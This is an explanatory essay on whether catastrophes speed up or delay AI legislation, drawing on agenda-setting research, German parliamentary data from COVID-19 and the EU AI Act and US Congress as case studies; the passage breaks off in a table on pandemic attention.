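# How Catastrophes Affect the Chances of AI Regulation

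## Why disasters bring some laws and delay others

Legislatures have to create much of AI governance, meaning the laws, standards and public bodies that control how companies build and use artificial intelligence. They can deal seriously with only a few issues at a time, and a catastrophe changes which issues those are. In the spring of 2020, COVID-19 kept members of the United States Congress at home. *During Disaster* (2021), by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, recounts that members held three series of votes between March and June, all on the pandemic, and moved the rest of their business to late in the year. A bill on AI would have waited too. But if an attacker killed several hundred people and investigators found that a chatbot had helped him plan the attack, Congress would probably be talking about AI within days.

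The pandemic is an unrelated catastrophe, meaning AI played no part in it. The imagined attack is an AI-attributed catastrophe, which officials and the public blame partly on AI, whatever its actual role. Political scientists have studied since the 1970s why some disasters lead to laws and others do not. Their cases are mostly American and concern oil, aviation, guns and nuclear power, so any conclusion about AI is an inference from other fields. The inference is fairly direct, though, and it gives opposite predictions for the two kinds of catastrophe.

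### Problems, proposals and politics

The usual starting point is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. He interviewed people who worked on health care and transport policy in Washington. Their accounts fit the "garbage can model" of organisations, in which problems and solutions arise separately and meet partly by chance, better than the picture of officials noticing a problem, listing the options and picking the best. Kingdon described three streams in policymaking that run largely independently of one another.

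The problem stream holds the conditions that people want government to do something about. Indicators such as a rising crime rate, feedback on existing programmes, or a sudden event can draw attention to a problem. The policy stream holds proposals, which specialists often draft years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens and major change becomes possible for a short time. Policy entrepreneurs, who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to, try to use this window.

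A disaster makes a problem urgent, but it doesn't supply a proposal for solving it, and it only sometimes changes the politics. The proposal may have to exist beforehand, because attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work one out from scratch. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) draw that conclusion from Kingdon, and add that most windows for policy change close before anything comes of them.

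The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows how much it matters to have proposals ready. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act within seven weeks. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference paper still marked as work in progress, reports that the political right had wanted many, perhaps most, of the act's provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks started more than a year after them and published its findings in 2004, after Congress had passed the act and created the Department of Homeland Security.

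### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon's term for the sudden event that pushes a problem forward was "focusing event", and he used it loosely, for disasters but also for symbols that catch on and for things that happened to policymakers personally. The political scientist Thomas Birkland, in *After Disaster* (1997), a study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, narrowed it to something that researchers could measure. His definition of a potential focusing event has five elements:

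- The event is sudden. Those who would rather keep the issue quiet get no time to prepare, and nobody can plan around it as they would around an election or a protest march.
- It is relatively rare. Where accidents of one kind happen often, specialists learn little from the next one.
- It does harm, or it reveals that greater harm is possible. A near miss can therefore qualify, and this is close to what writers on AI risk call a warning shot: an event short of the worst case that shows a larger danger.
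- The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community of interest. Kingdon's example was the airliner. Cars are more dangerous than aircraft, but one crash puts many deaths in one place on one day, and a scattering of road accidents does not.
- Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time, so officials have no head start in deciding what it means.

The term includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will draw or keep. Birkland calls his theory retrodictive, meaning that it explains an event's effect after researchers have watched the agenda for a while. He has used the two years following the event as his observation period. Many disasters produce only a burst of bad news coverage. A high death toll makes an event a candidate for lasting attention, but it is not enough to forecast that the event will get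 it.

A series of disasters tends to do more to bring about new laws than a single one. DeLeo and colleagues cite research on floods in which single disasters seldom opened a policy window, but accumulated experience did. Kingdon noticed the same pattern in his transport interviews, where every mention of air accidents came in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego and a DC-10 crash in Chicago within months of each other.

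COVID-19 took over the agenda despite failing to meet most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. American health officials knew of the outbreak at least a week before the general public did, the harm was worldwide, and the disease took weeks to arrive. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that a crisis which builds quickly and then lasts behaves differently from an earthquake or a plane crash. It can open several policy windows in succession, but the first laws are meant to relieve suffering. The eleven that Congress enacted by the autumn of 2020 dealt with money, testing, care and looser programme rules, and did little to prevent another pandemic. An event can therefore displace other issues without being a focusing event in Birkland's sense, and when it does, even laws based on the lessons of that event may be delayed.

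### Why attention fades and why policy jumps

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known account of how long public attention lasts. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), he used the environment as his example to argue that public alarm about most domestic "crises" follows a cycle and does not closely track real conditions. In the pre-problem stage, the condition exists, and may be bad, but few people care. People then become alarmed about it and enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would cost. Interest gradually declines, and by the post-problem stage it has moved elsewhere.

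A disaster can have a lasting effect on AI regulation even if public interest fades within months. Downs left it unclear whether government acts before or after the public realises the cost of solving the problem. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that this matters because an agency with staff, a budget and clients does not disappear when public interest does. They tested the cycle on 2,071 events in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the areas where they reported a marked difference, such as defence, welfare and transport, activity fell after the peak but still averaged 66 percent more than before it. The comparison is rough, because "before" covers only 1933 to 1939 for areas that peaked in the 1940s, and reorganising a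 bureau is not the same as changing a policy. Even so, it suggests that the date of enactment matters a great deal, since a statute passed during the alarm can outlive it, while a bill still in committee when the public realises the cost may be lost.

A second body of work is about why policy changes in jumps. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones borrowed the term "punctuated equilibrium" for their account of American policy, in which bursts of change interrupt long periods of stability. In Baumgartner and Jones (2000), *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, the stable periods depend on negative feedback. Pressure from one side prompts counter-pressure from another, so policy stays roughly where it was. This feedback is strongest under a policy monopoly, in which a small circle of agencies, legislators and industry controls an issue. The circle keeps control because the rules limit who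 may take part and a favourable image of the subject makes critics look uninformed or irresponsible.

In positive feedback, political leaders sense that the public is worried about an issue and talk about it, which makes the public worry more and the leaders talk more. If the issue also loses its favourable image, new committees and agencies can claim a share of it, and the group that used to run it loses control. This happened to nuclear power in the United States. Its image changed from cheap and plentiful energy to a hazard in need of supervision, and several congressional committees and a new regulator replaced the closed system that had promoted it. Baumgartner and Jones judge that the change was complete by 1974, five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people blame for the industry's decline. People easily credit a dramatic event with a trend that began earlier,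 so when looking back at a disaster, it helps to check whether policy was already changing.

The jumps come from a shortage of attention. Jones and Baumgartner argue in *The Politics of Attention* (2005) that governments receive far more information than they can use, and that they ignore some of it and give the rest too much weight. A catastrophe can therefore bring some laws and delay others, because a problem that gets onto a full agenda takes time from other problems. This helps AI legislation when AI is the problem that gets onto the agenda, and hurts it when AI is one of the problems that lose time.

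### A deadlock that broke and one that mostly held

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska and spilled part of its crude oil. Congress had long been unable to agree on oil-spill legislation. The spill ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills.

Several conditions helped. Television could show the whole country, in real time, oiled birds and sea mammals in a place that Americans thought of as untouched. Birkland doubts whether the same spill would have had the same effect twenty years earlier. Environmental groups testified to congressional committees more often than before and mentioned particular spills by name, while oil companies' representatives testified less often and talked about oil spills in general. The deadlock also helped in a way, because years of argument over a bill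 had left drafts and people who knew them, so nobody had to spend the time after the spill working out what a law might say.

Shootings in American schools have drawn at least as much attention and changed much less. After the Columbine shooting in 1999, people blamed easy access to guns, violent films, music and video games, lax parents, neglectful communities and underfunded prevention programmes. Birkland, drawing on earlier research with Regina Lawrence, found that nearly all of these explanations came up in Congress as well as in the press. Very few of them led to legislation. Congress cannot easily restrict entertainment, and schools are mainly a local matter, so it legislated where it could, with harsher penalties for the shooters and money for school security and violence prevention. One later exception came in June 2022, more than two decades after Columbine, when Congress passed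 the Bipartisan Safer Communities Act a month after the shooting in Uvalde, Texas. The act tightened background checks on gun buyers under 21.

One explanation for the difference is strategic. DeLeo and colleagues note that on a bitterly contested issue, each camp may flood the debate with its own version of the problem to crowd out the others. Birkland is not sure that a clearer cause would help. Compromise needs some vagueness, and he suggests that if an event did make the cause plain, defenders of existing policy might resist change harder. The spate of mass shootings may be an example.

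An attack planned with a chatbot would be more like a school shooting than an oil spill, because a person would have carried it out. Some people would blame the company that built the chatbot, and others would blame the supplier of the weapon or the police who missed the warning signs. Each explanation would lead to a different bill.

### Two expectations for AI

In theory, a catastrophe attributed to AI should push AI regulation up the legislative agenda. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues within a policy domain, and that interest groups then often try to widen the conflict or contain it. In AI policy, this would mean committee hearings and progress on stalled bills, though the school shootings show that hearings can fall far short of producing laws. An unrelated catastrophe should instead delay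 AI regulation, because lawmakers would turn to public health or defence and take some of the time from pending AI bills, though how much is an empirical question.

Both expectations can be right about the same event. Suppose the attacker with the chatbot released a pathogen and started an epidemic. The attack would put AI on the agenda, but the epidemic would fill the legislative calendar with relief bills, much as COVID-19 did. On that precedent, AI legislation might well come later, if at all, and the delay would be weak evidence of whether officials blamed AI.

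To choose between the two expectations, an analyst first has to know what the AI system did and whether the harm would have happened without it. The evidence may be slow to arrive. If investigators establish the chatbot's role eight months after the attack, officials and the public will already have settled on another explanation, and interest may have been declining for some time.

The public account of AI's part in a disaster can differ from the evidence, and the account has the more immediate political effect. Officials respond to a causal story, which is an account of who or what caused a harm, who is to blame and, by implication, what the remedy is. A disaster that people wrongly blame on AI may therefore bring hearings and bills, at least until someone corrects the record. If AI played a large part but nobody discovers it, the disaster will affect the agenda only as an unrelated one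 would.

Finally, whether attention leads to law, and to what kind of law, depends a lot on which proposals are ready. If the only finished drafts are about criminal penalties or surveillance, those are likely to pass, even if the inquiry later finds that the fault lay in how a company tested its model. An analyst can look up the drafts and who is promoting them before any disaster happens, but AI's role and the public account of it become known only afterwards.

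## Estimating how much attention an unrelated crisis takes

To estimate how far an unrelated catastrophe would set back AI legislation, an analyst can measure how much of the agenda the crisis occupies, judge the crisis proximity of AI (how easily advocates can present AI as relevant to managing the crisis), and ask whether the lost attention returns. An analyst can measure the crisis's share of the agenda within a few months by counting bills, but has to infer from earlier crises whether attention will return, because that takes years to observe.

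### Measuring the crisis's share of the agenda

Most research on crises covers only the policy area the crisis hit, such as gun control after a mass shooting. Knill and Steinebach (2022), in *What has happened and what has not happened due to the coronavirus disease pandemic*, asked instead which changes COVID-19 had prevented in other policy areas. They used the proposals that the government, members of parliament and the federal states put to the Bundestag, Germany's lower house. To an existing dataset of 7,675 proposals from 1975 to 2013, they added 1,626 more up to the end of February 2021.

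They sorted the proposals into 20 policy areas and worked out each area's agenda share, meaning its proposals as a percentage of the year's total. They then compared the share during the pandemic with the average for 2016 to 2019. The changes are relative to the area's own size, so an area that goes from 3 percent of the agenda to 6 percent has gained 100 percent. These were the largest movements:

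| Largest gains | Change in agenda share | Largest losses | Change in agenda share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic commerce | +252% | Immigration | −70% |
| Agriculture | +41% | International affairs | −29% |
| Education | +38% | Civil rights | −27% |
| Government operations | +32% | Technology | −26% |
| Social welfare | +24% | Environment | −24% |

Eight areas gained and the other twelve stayed level or lost. The researchers also read all 375 proposals from the pandemic period and found that, even in a crisis this severe, sponsors gave the pandemic as a reason for only 85 of them, or 23 percent. One of the 85 changed insolvency law so that companies in trouble because of COVID-19 could keep trading, and another cut value added tax from 19 to 16 percent.

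Proposals suit this kind of count because they appear soon after an event, while a final law may take years. In Germany they are also a fair guide to what becomes law, since 555 of the 731 proposals in the 2013–2017 parliament passed. Most bills in the United States Congress never get a vote, so the number introduced would be a much poorer guide there, and an analyst would do better to count committee hearings and votes.

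Health is not among the areas that gained, which is odd for a pandemic. After the Bundestag declared a health emergency, ministers took most health measures by executive order and the sixteen states decided most of the restrictions on personal freedom, so a count of bills misses these measures. A similar count for AI would need to include executive orders and regional laws.

The percentages also make the changes look more dramatic than they were, because agenda shares go up and down in ordinary years too. Knill and Steinebach calculated how far an area's share usually departs from its average over the previous four years. They found that only five of the 20 areas moved further than that during the pandemic, and they singled out domestic commerce, immigration and culture. The other 15 moved less than usual.

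The figure for technology needs particular care because technology is the category nearest to AI, yet it covers far more than AI. Technology was also one of five areas whose share in 2016–2019 was at least one and a half times its long-run level, so part of the 26 percent loss may be a return to normal that would have happened without COVID-19. But the researchers chose Germany as a country where crowding out should be hard to find, since its strong bureaucracy and committee system can handle many issues at once. A weaker legislature might lose more attention to such issues. A quarter seems a reasonable rough starting figure for an issue like AI, with a wide margin on both sides.

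### Judging the crisis proximity of AI

Knill and Steinebach explain the pattern of gains and losses by how close each policy area is to the crisis. Every policy area has people who want major change and compete with people in other areas for the government's attention. When a crisis comes, they try to present their own issue as part of it. In theory anyone could succeed with a clever enough argument, but the facts of the crisis make it easier for some. In a pandemic that closes businesses, it is easy to argue for unemployment benefits and hard to argue for equal rights for same-sex couples.

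To test this, the researchers counted the proposals in each area that cited the pandemic. Each additional proposal was associated with a change in the area's agenda share that was about seven percentage points higher. When they left out the five areas that had been unusually prominent beforehand, the effect was the same size but fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

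The correlation arises partly because the same bills count toward both measures. An insolvency bill that cites the pandemic, for example, also adds to domestic commerce's share of bills. The test does show that the areas that gained share did so largely through crisis bills. It is weaker evidence that an advocate who finds a good crisis argument will get a bill onto the agenda that would otherwise have stayed off it.

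AI bills differ in crisis proximity, so an analyst should judge each one separately. In a pandemic, a rule about AI tools that help design pathogens would be close to the crisis, while a rule about copyright in training data would be remote. In a war, limits on military AI would be close, but protections for children who use chatbots would not. One test is to write the sentence a sponsor would use to justify the bill as a response to the crisis, as the sponsors of those 85 German proposals had to. If the sentence needs several steps of argument, the bill is probably remote.

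Losing attention can sometimes help a bill. Knill and Steinebach concede that attention can polarise an issue until only trivial changes are possible, and that politicians may compromise more readily on an issue they no longer consider strategically important. Knill and Steinebach still expect attention to help more often than not, at least with major reforms. Losing attention would most plausibly help a technical AI bill that the parties had nearly agreed on before the crisis.

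### Whether lost attention comes back

If a parliament dealt with the postponed bills after a crisis, the crisis would only delay them by some months. Knill and Steinebach could not check whether this happened after COVID-19, because the pandemic was still going on, so they studied four economic crises in Germany: the recessions of 1982 and 1994, the end of the dot-com boom in the early 2000s, and the financial crisis of 2008–2009. For each crisis, they compared how much agenda share each of the 20 areas gained or lost during the crisis with its share over the following four years, measured against its long-run average.

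There was no sign in the 80 cases that issues made up for lost attention after a crisis. Issues with bigger losses did not tend to have higher shares of attention afterwards. A check around the next federal election gave a similar result, with a hint that issues which had lost attention kept losing it. Housing and education lost attention in all four crises.

One reason may be that hardly anyone notices the delay. Existing programmes continue, budgets stay roughly stable, and voters seldom protest the absence of a reform they never saw. Legislators therefore come under little pressure to make up the time. Punctuated equilibrium theory suggests the same, since in that theory an issue needs a shock of its own to reach the top of the agenda.

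Three cases did rebound strongly, each to more than twice its usual share. Environmental policy almost vanished from the agenda in the 1982 crisis, then came back when Germans saw their forests dying and blamed sulphur dioxide from industry. Attention to energy fell 43 percent in the financial crisis and recovered after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when opponents of nuclear power cited the accident to push for a faster change in energy policy. Attention to foreign trade fell 67 percent in the 1990s crisis and recovered without a disaster, because Germany had to make new agreements with the post-Soviet states and adapt its laws to the European single market.

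This suggests that AI could recover the attention it lost to an unrelated crisis if a new event made AI itself the problem, or if an international commitment obliged legislators to act. Without either, the German evidence favours assuming that AI returns to its usual share of the agenda, with no extra time to make up for what it missed.

Knill and Steinebach go further and say that changes neglected during a crisis are "rather likely to never happen at all". Their data do not quite support that, because they measure each policy area's share of the agenda and do not track individual bills. Once an area returns to its ordinary share, legislators may pass the reform that the crisis delayed instead of whatever would have come next. The evidence also comes from one country and from economic crises, which may differ from a pandemic or a war. Overall, it is good evidence against a general rebound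 but much weaker evidence about what happens to any particular bill.

### Public worry and public attention

The "finite pool of worry" hypothesis holds that people have limited emotional resources for worry, so when they worry more about one threat, they worry less about others. This would make the public less likely to bring an issue back after a crisis displaced it. The related "finite pool of attention" hypothesis makes the same claim about what people read, discuss and think about. Researchers tested both hypotheses during COVID-19, usually with climate change as the competing threat.

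*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention hypotheses* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) followed six metropolitan areas in the United States, Italy and China through the pandemic, using surveys of what people were paying attention to and worrying about, along with data from Twitter and the news. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. The result was the same in a large American sample of people who were questioned repeatedly.

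Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) found similar results in Britain. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, they surveyed the same 1,858 people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people rated climate change as serious as they had before. Their rating of how serious it was for "you and your family" fell by only a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Even in lockdown, 55 percent called climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33 percent chose COVID-19.

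Over the same period, people wrote much less about climate change. Evensen and colleagues examined about 124 million tweets posted from the UK. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145 percent of them from March 2019 to February 2020 and in 0.064 percent from March to August 2020, a fall of more than half. Some of that fall might have happened anyway, since the earlier months included the school climate strikes, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires.

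Other researchers studied climate tweets from 2019 to 2021 and concluded that worry had fallen too. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people posted fewer tweets about climate change, and those tweets contained less fear and anger. The dispute is about whether the tone of tweets measures worry. People who keep tweeting about climate during a pandemic may differ from those who stop, so a calmer tone could come from a change in who is tweeting. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid this problem, so they seem to be better evidence about worry.

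The average can hide differences between people, however. Verachtert, Stiers and Hooghe (2022), in *Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?*, surveyed 634 Belgian parents in 2019 and 2020 and found no significant overall change in environmental attitudes. But concern for the environment fell among parents who agreed that green measures should wait to save the economy, and rose among those who disagreed. The researchers asked that question only in 2020, so perhaps some parents agreed because they had already lost interest in the environment. If the effect is real, a crisis that damages the economy would reduce support for AI regulation mainly among people who see it as a burden on business.

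It is also doubtful that concern about AI would hold up as well as concern about climate change did. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate had become a "permanent member" of people's worries by 2020, since familiarity tends to make opinions stable. They cite earlier research in which concern about climate did fall during the recession that began in 2008, when the issue was less established. Wars may also differ from pandemics. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health and sleep, cites work in which worry about climate fell during armed conflict, and it describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed. If most people's views of AI are still unsettled, a crisis may displace their worry about it more easily than the COVID-19 studies imply.

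Attention is the more useful quantity for a forecast because officials often act on what is in the news. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) gives an unusually clear example from two storms in India. One killed 278 people in May 1999, on the day that a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, a month after Columbine. American network news covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no US government relief. The other storm, about the same size, had been on television a year earlier, on a day with less other news. The US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, which released aid.

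Two storms are weak evidence, so Eisensee and Strömberg studied about 5,000 natural disasters abroad between 1968 and 2002. Severe disasters get more coverage and more relief, so simply comparing the two could not show that coverage increases relief. The researchers therefore looked for something that would reduce coverage without changing how much help the victims needed, and used the Olympic Games and the number of minutes that news programmes gave to their top three stories. A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. These are large effects, given that about 10 percent of all the disasters made the news and about 20 percent received relief.

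The effect varied by disaster, because a catastrophic earthquake would get relief whatever else was happening and a minor landslide would get none even on the quietest day. Averaged over all disasters, news coverage probably raised the chance of relief by no more than 16 percentage points. For disasters that made the news only when little else was going on, the estimate was around 70 points, with a wide margin of error. These numbers don't carry over to AI bills, because a legislature passing a statute faces far more obstacles than an ambassador releasing a small sum of money. But the pattern probably does, so an unrelated crisis should do the most damage to bills that were close to getting a hearing or a vote, and little to those that were certain to pass or already hopeless.

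### When the agenda grows or shrinks

The estimate so far assumes a fixed agenda, in which any attention the crisis gains is taken from other issues. But some parliaments did more work during COVID-19. *Legislative Behaviour of MPs in the Czech Republic in Times of Covid-19 Pandemic* (Hájek, 2021) found that the numbers of bills and recorded votes both rose substantially. About half of the bills and a third of the votes concerned the pandemic.

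The lower house of the Czech parliament adopted 66 bills in 2019, 114 in 2020, 77 in 2021 and 63 in 2022, according to Mansfeldova (2023), in *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic*. If half of the 2020 bills had concerned the pandemic, 57 would have been on other subjects. That is only 14 percent fewer than in 2019, but their share of the total would have halved, so an analyst who looked only at shares would greatly overestimate the loss. This is only an illustration, because Hájek's figure of a half is for bills proposed, not bills adopted.

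The parliament passed more laws than usual, but it also used emergency procedures more often and apparently left more bills unfinished. More than half of the lower house's 117 sessions in the 2017–2021 term were extraordinary ones, called mainly for urgent business. The Speaker declared a "state of legislative emergency", which allows shortened debates, eleven times, compared with two or three times in a normal term. Mansfeldova also cites a Czech Television report with a headline about a record number of bills left undebated at the end of the term.

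The German figures also cast doubt on the idea that the agenda has a fixed size. If the totals in Knill and Steinebach are right, the Bundestag received about 209 proposals a year from 2014 to 2019, then 375 in the fourteen months to February 2021. Excluding the 85 that cited the pandemic, the later rate was still about 249 a year. This comparison overstates the increase, because the earlier years include an election and the long coalition talks after it, when a parliament does little. Still, with more proposals overall, technology's share could have fallen by a quarter without any fall in the number of technology proposals. An analyst should therefore record counts as well as shares, and treat a fall in both as much stronger evidence of crowding out than a fall in share alone.

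Elsewhere, legislative capacity shrank. *Pandemic Parliaments*, a survey of Canadian legislatures up to the end of April 2020, found that six of the ten that had met since the outbreak had done so only once. Alberta's met nine times because its premier argued that the legislature was an essential service. The Venice Commission's *Observatory on emergency situations*, a collection of emergency rules kept by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, records that Bulgaria's assembly limited its regular sittings to two days a week and gave priority to bills about the emergency. In such a parliament, a bill unrelated to the emergency gets a smaller share of fewer hours.

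A parliament that is closing down may still pass a bill that is ready. On 12 March 2020, all parties in Canada's federal parliament agreed to adjourn for over a month. *The Adaptation of Parliament's Multiple Roles to COVID-19* recounts that the same deal included passing the bill to implement the trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, which had nothing to do with the virus. An AI bill at the same stage might pass in the same way, but one that still needed hearings would not.

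### Working out the cost of a delay

A simple calculation can turn these judgements into a forecast. Suppose an AI bill has a 20 percent chance of passing each year. Its chance of failing three years in a row is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, so its chance of passing within three years is 49 percent.

Suppose a pandemic lowers the bill's yearly chance of passing from 20 percent to 10 percent for the first 18 months. The chance that the bill fails throughout the three years is then 0.9 to the power of 1.5 for the crisis period, multiplied by 0.8 to the power of 1.5 for the following 18 months, or 61 percent. Its chance of passing within three years therefore drops from 49 percent to 39 percent. This assumes that the yearly chance merely returns to 20 percent after the crisis, without rising further to make up for the lost time. The bill would then need about nine and a half more months to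 reach 49 percent.

To make up fully for the crisis, legislators would have to give the bill enough extra time afterwards to restore its original 49 percent chance by the end of the third year. The yearly chance in the second 18 months would then have to rise to about 29 percent, nearly one and a half times its level before the crisis. Knill and Steinebach found no general tendency to catch up in this way, so 39 percent is the better default forecast unless there is a specific reason to expect a rebound.

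The size of the initial loss is just as uncertain. The following table adds two cases. In one, the yearly chance falls by the same percentage as the German agenda share for technology, and in the other, by the same percentage as the share for immigration. A bill's chances may not fall in proportion to its area's share of proposals, so the results show only how much the assumption matters.

| Effect on the yearly chance for 18 months | Chance of passing within 18 months | Chance of passing within three years |
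|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 28% | 49% |
| Falls by 26%, no catch-up | 21% | 44% |
| Falls by half, no catch-up | 15% | 39% |
| Falls by half, full catch-up | 15% | 49% |
| Falls by 70%, no catch-up | 9% | 35% |

Catch-up comes after month 18, so it does not change the chance of passing by then. It is of little use if an election in month 18 would replace the bill's supporters, or if the danger the bill addresses might arrive before then. The calculation also assumes that the bill stays before the legislature unchanged. A bill that lapses at the end of a legislative term may return to a different committee or in a weaker form, and its yearly chance of passing after the crisis could then be lower than 20 percent.

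## Checking the estimate against COVID-19

When COVID-19 reached Europe and the United States in early 2020, the European Union was preparing a general law on AI, and members of Congress were introducing a growing number of AI bills. The pandemic therefore provides a check on the rough estimate that an unrelated crisis reduces legislative attention to an issue like AI by about a quarter.

COVID-19 also provides a way to check whether AI later regains some of the attention it loses at first. This could happen if a pandemic makes governments take all global catastrophic risks (events that could severely harm humanity worldwide) more seriously, because AI often appears on lists of them.

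### The EU's AI law came a few months late

The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, planned in January 2020 to propose binding rules on AI in the last quarter of that year. On 19 February it published a white paper setting out the policy options and asked for comments by 19 May. After the pandemic arrived, the Commission extended the deadline to 31 May and later to 14 June, according to Agence Europe's *Public consultation on artificial intelligence extended to June 14* (2020). The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the eventual proposal records 1,215 contributions to the consultation.

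Meanwhile, officials were deciding which of the year's plans could wait. In a draft revision from April, the European Commission (2020) wrote that the AI law "could be possibly postponed to Q1 2021, but preferably not later". Officials thought a rule on common phone chargers could wait too, partly because it had no direct link to COVID-19. They also considered delaying the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms. Agence Europe's *European Commission delays many initiatives because of COVID-19* (2020) reported that it might be postponed to early 2021.

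The European Commission made the final decision on 27 May, in the annex to its *Adjusted Commission Work Programme 2020* (2020). It moved nine initiatives, including the AI law, from 2020 to 2021. The Digital Services Act kept its original date.

This difference suggests that policymakers partly choose which issues count as close to a crisis. Both laws dealt with digital technology and had the same target date, and the April draft gave no pandemic-related reason to hurry either of them. By late May, the European Commission counted the platform law among the initiatives that were essential or would support the recovery, but it left out the AI law without saying why. It proposed the platform law in December. Perhaps that law was further along, or mattered more to the Commission's leaders.

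The Commission said the delays would leave time to learn from the crisis and consult people properly. It also had less time, having adopted 291 decisions and other acts since the crisis began, almost none of them planned. The European Commission's *2021 Commission work programme* (2020) promised to deliver the postponed initiatives. That gave the AI law a better way back onto the agenda than most issues had in the German parliament after past recessions, because anyone could check a published list to see whether the Commission had kept its promise.

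The AI law then missed its new date too, for a reason that had little to do with the virus. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which checks the analysis behind the Commission's proposals, met on 16 December 2020 and rejected the analysis for the AI law. The board wanted a clearer account of the options, of how the law would fit with separate plans on liability, and of whether the costs would keep small companies out of the market. The Commission submitted a new version on 23 February and got approval in March. It presented the proposal on 21 April 2021, according to the EU data protection authorities' *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021).

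Nobody can know when the proposal would have appeared without a pandemic, but the dates are consistent with a delay of between 26 days and nearly four months. The shorter figure assumes that the only effect was the 26 extra days of consultation, which pushed back every later step by the same amount. The Commission would then otherwise have presented the proposal on 26 March. The longer figure assumes that it would have met its original target at the very end of December. This seems less likely, because the board would probably have found the same faults in an analysis written in a normal year, and correcting them took three months. But officials with fewer emergencies to deal with might have written a better analysis the first time.

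Other work on AI continued throughout. In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted resolutions on AI ethics, liability and copyright, and the ethics resolution included the full text of a possible regulation. The same month, the heads of EU governments asked for a clear definition of high-risk AI. The EU did not finish the AI Act until 2024, so even a four-month delay was a small part of the total time.

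### Congress set records for AI bills

In the United States, the totals show no loss. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) describes the 116th Congress, which sat in 2019 and 2020, as the most AI-focused up to then. *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), Stanford HAI's summary of the same research, reports that AI came up about three times as often as in the previous Congress.

The growth continued in 2021. Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022) counted 506 mentions of AI in the two years of the 116th Congress and 295 in the first year of the 117th, 17 percent above the earlier yearly average. Omaar's *U.S. AI Policy Report Card* (2022) notes that members proposed 130 AI bills in 2021, compared with one in 2015.

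But a two-year total can hide a few months of low activity. Half of the 116th Congress was over before the pandemic began, and from March to June 2020 the only votes were on COVID-19. Committee work recovered sooner than voting. DeLeo and colleagues note that the House of Representatives allowed remote hearings and a form of proxy voting from May 2020. *Congressional activity on artificial intelligence is heating up*, by the lawyers Schwartz and Capati (2020), listed six bills that were pending by August and would affect the American AI industry.

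The record is also compatible with a substantial loss. If mentions of AI would otherwise have risen fourfold and the pandemic prevented a quarter of them, they would have risen threefold, as Stanford HAI reported. Nobody knows whether a fourfold rise was likely. Monthly counts of AI hearings and bills, compared with those for a subject with a similar trend and more obvious relevance to the pandemic, would be better evidence than annual totals. For a forecast, it makes sense to subtract the expected loss from the trend, because using last year's level would exaggerate the damage to a fast-growing issue.

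Several AI measures became law despite the pandemic. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* lists at least four laws from the 116th Congress that dealt with AI or had provisions on it. Among them, the annual defence act included the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, a plan to coordinate federal research, and the government's spending act for 2021 included the AI in Government Act, on how federal agencies use AI.

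Both came at the end of the session and were part of large bills that Congress had to pass. DeLeo and colleagues report that such bills took up most of the shortened voting weeks in the second half of 2020, so an AI measure included in one of them could pass while a separate AI bill waited. The yearly chance of passing calculated earlier may therefore fall much less for a bill that its sponsors can attach to the budget or the defence act.

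These laws placed few demands on AI companies. Members of Congress had also introduced bills on facial recognition, deepfakes and algorithmic bias, but Congress passed no general law regulating private companies' use of AI. The pandemic was probably not the main obstacle, because Congress passed no such law in 2021 or 2022 either, when the emergency took up less of its time.

### How much attention the pandemic received

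DeLeo and colleagues measured how far COVID-19 took over the agenda by counting entries in the Congressional Record, which reports what members say on the floor, and stories in the New York Times. They searched for the names of five diseases: COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu and Ebola. Their data cover 103 quarters, from 1995 to the third quarter of 2020. The average quarter had about 40 entries in the Record and 183 stories in the newspaper.

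They then used a regression to estimate how these counts changed as the number of human cases rose. Because some diseases have far more cases than others, the researchers measured each disease's cases in standard deviations, a unit based on how much that disease's case numbers varied from quarter to quarter. The table shows how they interpreted the results.

| Outbreak | One standard deviation, in cases | Change in Congressional Record entries | Change in New York Times stories |
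|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1,729,032 | almost +70% | more than +300% |
| SARS | 685 | +16% (weak evidence) | +32% |
| Avian influenza | 8 | +32% | no clear effect |
| Ebola, 2014 epidemic | 1,526 | no clear effect | +39% |

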